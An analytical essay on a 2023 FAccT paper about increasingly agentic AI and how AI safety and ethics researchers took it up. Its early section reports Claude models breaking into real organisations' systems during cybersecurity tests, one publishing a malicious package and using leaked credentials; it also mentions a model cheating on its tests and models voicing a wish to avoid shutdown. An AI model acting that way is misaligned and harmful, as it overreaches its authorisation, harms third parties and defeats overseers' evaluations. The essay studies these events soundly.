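An instrumental goal is one that helps a system reach another goal. Some, such as the paper's example of acquiring money, are useful for almost any purpose. Safety researchers worry about these goals because power over other people is similarly useful, so a system might seek it even without malicious instructions.

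The evidence in 2023 was thin. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found in 2022 that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to say it wanted to gain wealth or wanted to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues cautioned that expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it.

Evidence of action came three years later, in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In the September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour more harshly. In each test, a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the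 connection open. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for a phone number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

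The paper uses this as its example of an instrumental goal, and the model acted on it. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. The incident supports the prediction that systems will adopt harmful intermediate goals nobody gave them, but it does not show a general drive for power, which remains the more speculative part of the argument.

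Human carelessness explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. A critic in AI ethics could fairly say that people caused the incidents, because they told the models to carry out cyberattacks, ran them without the usual safeguards, left the internet connected and never specified which systems were off limits. Chan and colleagues would agree that those people are responsible. To test whether better instructions would have been enough, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

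One claim that mattered greatly at FAccT was that the harms of agentic systems would often fall on marginalised people. These incidents cannot be used to test it, because the victims Anthropic describes were mostly companies and their users.

### The silence on extinction

The body of the paper never mentions extinction, existential risk or artificial general intelligence. It comes closest in a quotation from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who looked forward to creating "beings of far greater intelligence than current humans". Chan and colleagues use the remark only to illustrate researchers' ambitions.

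The omission made the argument easier to accept, because readers could agree about rents, recommenders and reward hacking without accepting longtermism or any forecast of superhuman machines. They could check much of the argument against existing systems, and critics had less reason to accuse the paper of the hype that Gebru and her coauthors saw in the pause letter.

But the paper gave readers little idea of how bad the worst outcome might be. The authors admit that tracking who uses large amounts of computing power poses serious privacy risks, but such tracking is easier to justify if the alternative could be a permanent loss of human control. The paper also discusses reward hacking and instrumental goals under the heading "Harms Yet To Be Identified", although safety researchers had been describing the harm they feared from instrumental goals since at least 2008. Kulveit and colleagues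 write plainly that disempowerment could lead to human extinction. A FAccT reader who noticed Krueger's name on both papers could reasonably wonder whether the earlier paper had left out part of its authors' motivation.

### The remedies

Chan and colleagues took many of their remedies from AI ethics. Audits usually examine systems already in use, so the researchers proposed small experiments and simulations before deployment. They warned that finding no harm would not prove a system safe. Anthropic's experience supports the warning, because its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. Chan and colleagues also recommended documenting systems with datasheets, model cards and "reward reports", which record what a system appears to be optimising.

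The paper also called for metrics of agency, so that researchers could study whether agency causes harm. METR's time horizon is a partial metric. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, which is related to long-term planning, but not how directly the model affects the world. The GPT-5.6 Sol result also shows that agency is harder to measure when a system cheats on its tests.

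Other proposals would restrict development or use. Governments could track and limit computing power to slow the growth of agency. They could also bar systems above an agreed threshold of agency from energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Communities could gain more control over the data that developers need. The paper also cites Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator that would examine each system before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

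Some of this has become law in the EU. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers must also notify the European Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. The Act lists "level of autonomy" among the criteria for deciding whether other models pose such a risk, but it doesn't set a level of agency above which models are barred from a sector. It also doesn't require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, which was the central idea of Tutt's proposal.

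## How was the paper received, and who took it up?

Researchers in AI governance adopted the paper's definition of agency and then rewrote much of it. The most notable response from AI ethics came from Margaret Mitchell, who had helped write the reply to the pause letter. In 2025, she and three colleagues repeated the paper's warning about increasingly agentic systems but doubted that machines have agency at all.

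Nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal of the paper, and there seems to have been little discussion of it on online AI safety forums. The most direct criticism in print is Timaite and Castelle's rejection of "increasing agency", which appeared two years after the paper. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, did announce the paper in May 2023. One coauthor, Micah Carroll, worked there, and three others had been interns. The centre asked whether AI systems are "just another tool" and answered, "not when we give them agency!" That slogan is blunter than the paper, and critics in AI ethics were unlikely to accept it.

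Later authors often cite the paper only in passing. For example, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) cites it for the point that errors spread into records and later decisions once an AI system can change other systems. Such citations don't show whether later authors accept the paper's argument.

### A term for governance research

OpenAI took up the word "agentic" before the end of 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, followed Chan and colleagues in writing of "agentic AI systems" because the phrase describes a property that systems can have more or less of. They also agreed that this property does not imply consciousness. (They cite the paper a second time for what counts as "level 3" autonomous driving, apparently by mistake, which is a reason not to read much into citation counts.)

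But they chose four components of their own: how difficult and varied a system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it works without supervision, which they called "independent execution". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) pairs independent execution with directness of impact, but a system can have one without the other. A program that researches a question for a week and then gives its user a report works independently, but it affects the world only if the user acts on the report.

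The OpenAI researchers were also more optimistic about agency. One of their examples is a radiology tool that writes reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions, which could let a radiologist serve many more patients. They looked for practices that would make such systems safe to use, whereas Chan and colleagues had also considered limiting how much agency systems are given.

Shavit and colleagues went further on responsibility than the FAccT paper, in which Chan and colleagues had largely left open how to divide it between companies. They held that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agentic system causes. In their example, someone outside Japan asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company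 running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted everyone to agree on best practices in advance, so that it would be clear who had departed from them.

Chan returned to FAccT in June 2024 with *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a paper about keeping track of agents once people are using them. It combined the four characteristics into one definition of agency, the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to do so. Under this new definition, the climate model has little agency because it mainly makes predictions.

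They assessed three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Identifiers would let a website or a bank recognize that it is dealing with an agent. Real-time monitoring would let companies watch what agents do, and activity logs would help investigators later. They argued that testing before release is not enough because users may connect a model to new tools or give it new instructions.

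In one of their examples, which combines a classic FAccT subject with agents, a company has an agent screen applicants, interview them, choose whom to hire and then assess their work. Any bias could become entrenched, and its worst effects might appear only when someone compares many companies. But the paper also covers concerns more typical of AI safety, such as agents that help untrained people develop biological or chemical weapons. Chan and the other authors did not call for immediate adoption of the three measures, partly because of the implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

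Only Chan, Krueger and Nitarshan Rajkumar worked on both FAccT papers. Several of the new coauthors came from GovAI. Rismani, Bhatt and Weller, who had brought AI ethics experience to the first paper, did not work on the second.

### The AI Agent Index

In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the four characteristics to define an AI agent when they compiled a public database of 67 systems available at the end of 2024. Since the definition has no scale, they compared candidates with ChatGPT-4o and left out those that were not meaningfully more agentic. This threshold is workable, but it depends on the compilers' judgment and on a product that soon became outdated.

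Casper and colleagues also made small fixes to the definition. Long-term planning now meant making a plan and carrying it out, so predicting the distant future no longer counted. They left even AutoGPT off the list because they classed it as a framework for building agents.

The index found that developers disclosed little about safety. Documentation was available for 47 of the 67 systems, but only 13 had a published safety policy and only 6 had published results from outside safety tests. None of the 2023 paper's authors worked on this edition, but three of the index's authors had written *Visibility into AI Agents* with Chan, so the definition spread partly through Chan's own collaborators.

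The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 systems in more depth, as of the end of 2025. Yawen Duan coauthored both this edition and the 2023 paper, and the index thanks Chan for comments. It replaces the four characteristics with four criteria, all of which a system must meet. It cites the 2023 paper for each criterion but does not say which characteristic each corresponds to, so the last column below is an interpretation.

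| Criterion | What a system must do | Closest characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Perform most tasks independently, though the user may make critical decisions | Directness of impact |
| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level goal, reliably using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions | Long-term planning |
| Environmental interaction | Choose its tools and make changes on a computer | Directness of impact |
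| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new but related tasks | Underspecification |

The new criteria are easier to apply because two people can agree on, for example, whether a system used a tool three times. Generality, which Chan and colleagues had deliberately left out, is now a criterion, and goal-directedness is no longer a separate one. The names of three of the four criteria match dimensions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had proposed.

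A separate rule excludes agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, however much they do without supervision. This is sensible for a database of the most widely used products, but a regulator who wanted to restrict agents in hospitals or courts, as Chan and colleagues suggested, could not rely on the index to find them.

Staufer and colleagues also take the ethics community's objection to the vocabulary seriously. They use words such as "agentic", "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand, but warn in a footnote that these words may make software seem misleadingly human and obscure the people and institutions around it.

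Safety disclosure remained poor. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation specific to agents. Most agents also relied on models from a few companies, with other firms adding software on top, so no single company was clearly responsible for the result.

### A stricter proposal from AI ethics

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues credit Chan and colleagues with noting the urgent need to address the risks of increasing agency. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

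Mitchell and her coauthors write mainly of "autonomy" rather than "agency", because philosophers commonly explain agency through intentional action, which involves beliefs, desires and reasons, and nobody has shown that AI agents have these. Chan and colleagues had already excluded mental states from their definition, and Mitchell's group still uses the phrase "agentic levels", so much of this disagreement is about words.

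They adapted five such levels from earlier work. Each level gives the model more control over how a program runs than the one before, and leaves less to the developer and the user. The examples in the table are illustrative and describe a program that handles customer complaints.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
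| Router | Which path the program follows | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Starts a refund and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Checks the order, pays the refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program for a complaint that nobody had planned for |

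The scale ranks all systems in a single order, which the four characteristics cannot do, but it leaves out how directly a system affects people. For example, a second-level router that automatically rejects loan applications can do serious harm, while a fifth-level agent that writes code in a sealed test environment may do none.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk generally rises with autonomy. An inaccurate model may choose the wrong tool at one level of autonomy and make a series of compounding errors at the next. An attacker may also hijack an agent to leak confidential information, then use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances. Other risks are more familiar from AI ethics. For example, agents that replace workers could widen the gap between the people who build the technology and those who supplied its data, often without consent. Mitchell and colleagues accept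 that autonomy also has benefits, such as helping a blind person use a busy staircase, but they prefer systems that leave people some control.

Mitchell's group is particularly concerned about risks to safety, including loss of life, and warns that a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. AI safety researchers had been saying much the same for years. The group also opposes building fully autonomous agents for any purpose, a stricter remedy than the FAccT paper's limits on certain sectors.

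It is unclear how much this would prohibit, because their paper defines full autonomy in two ways. Its table of levels counts any system that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the ordinary coding agents of 2026. Elsewhere it defines fully autonomous systems as those that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to certain files and commands might be acceptable. The second definition is easier to defend, but a rule based on it would depend heavily on how well the constraints worked.

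### How far apart are the two communities?

These examples show individual researchers borrowing from one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a broader pattern in co-authorship. They used keyword searches and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, including FAccT, between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, according to which keywords appeared.

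They report, as their main result, that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one community. If safety and ethics researchers had chosen coauthors without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in this network were mixed, and the figure does not seem to account for them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were within their own community. For every 100 collaborations between the communities, those percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, were within a single community. The numbers are consistent only if the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would exclude the people most likely to connect the two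 communities.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a small number of people connect the two communities. They traced the shortest chains of coauthors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. (They refer to 5% of papers in the abstract, but their results are about authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many coauthors, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics.

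Their measure of distance suggests a real but modest separation. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%, so AI ethics is itself quite scattered.

Studying coauthorship also misses other kinds of influence, such as when Mitchell's group cited Chan and colleagues without writing anything with them. Roytburg and Miller's study also leaves out journals and preprints, where much AI safety research appears. They do not name the 2023 paper or discuss its authors, so their results cannot show whether Chan or Krueger was an important link.

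Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar their two sets of papers were, using software that assigns similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. The two sets became more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. They caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform. Another possible cause is that both fields turned to large language models at about the same time.

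Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's closer reading suggests that the two communities have converged more in their subjects than in their methods. Both now study agents, but ethics researchers focus more on harm to the people who interact with them, while safety researchers tend to study agents that act alone or with other agents. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not cite the 2023 paper, and their results do not link the trend to it.

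### Bridge or cover?

Papers can sound alike even when their authors disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the dispute. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side. In "disengagement", they refuse to discuss their differences, for instance by urging everyone to concentrate on technical work. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share conferences or committees but avoid the hard questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour "critical bridging", in which people state their disagreements openly and work together where they can.

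Bridging can mean connecting the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or working on problems they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concentrate on shared problems and hope that closer relations will follow. The 2023 paper fits this approach because it presents delayed harms and the loss of collective control as problems for both communities. But it does not address the dispute between them, so it lacks the open disagreement that makes bridging "critical".

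When the two communities coexist, people in one may co-opt the other's concerns, using them as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. A sceptic could bring this charge against the 2023 paper because its first author had funding from AI safety philanthropies, the paper did not mention extinction, and none of the coauthors with the clearest background in AI ethics worked on the follow-up at FAccT.

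The charge is weak as a criticism of Chan and colleagues' commitments. They endorsed audits, documentation and democratic control of data, all of which would constrain AI companies, and Chan was still writing about biased hiring and concentrated power a year later. The charge is stronger on methods, because both of Chan's FAccT papers are conceptual and neither draws on work with the people whom agents might harm.

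Funding could influence which kinds of cooperation survive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some funders encourage confrontation, but they did not study funding or the social differences between the communities. On the social differences, they cite a 2024 article by Ahmed and colleagues, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Chan's grants are an example of how AI safety money can support work aimed at an ethics audience. That support could be seen as outreach or as capture, and the grants alone are not enough evidence to decide between the two.

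Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also concede that confrontation may be useful where compromise would weaken regulation. Mitchell's record offers some support for this. Mitchell publicly rejected the pause campaign in 2023, then in 2025 called for a stricter limit on AI agents than Chan and colleagues had.
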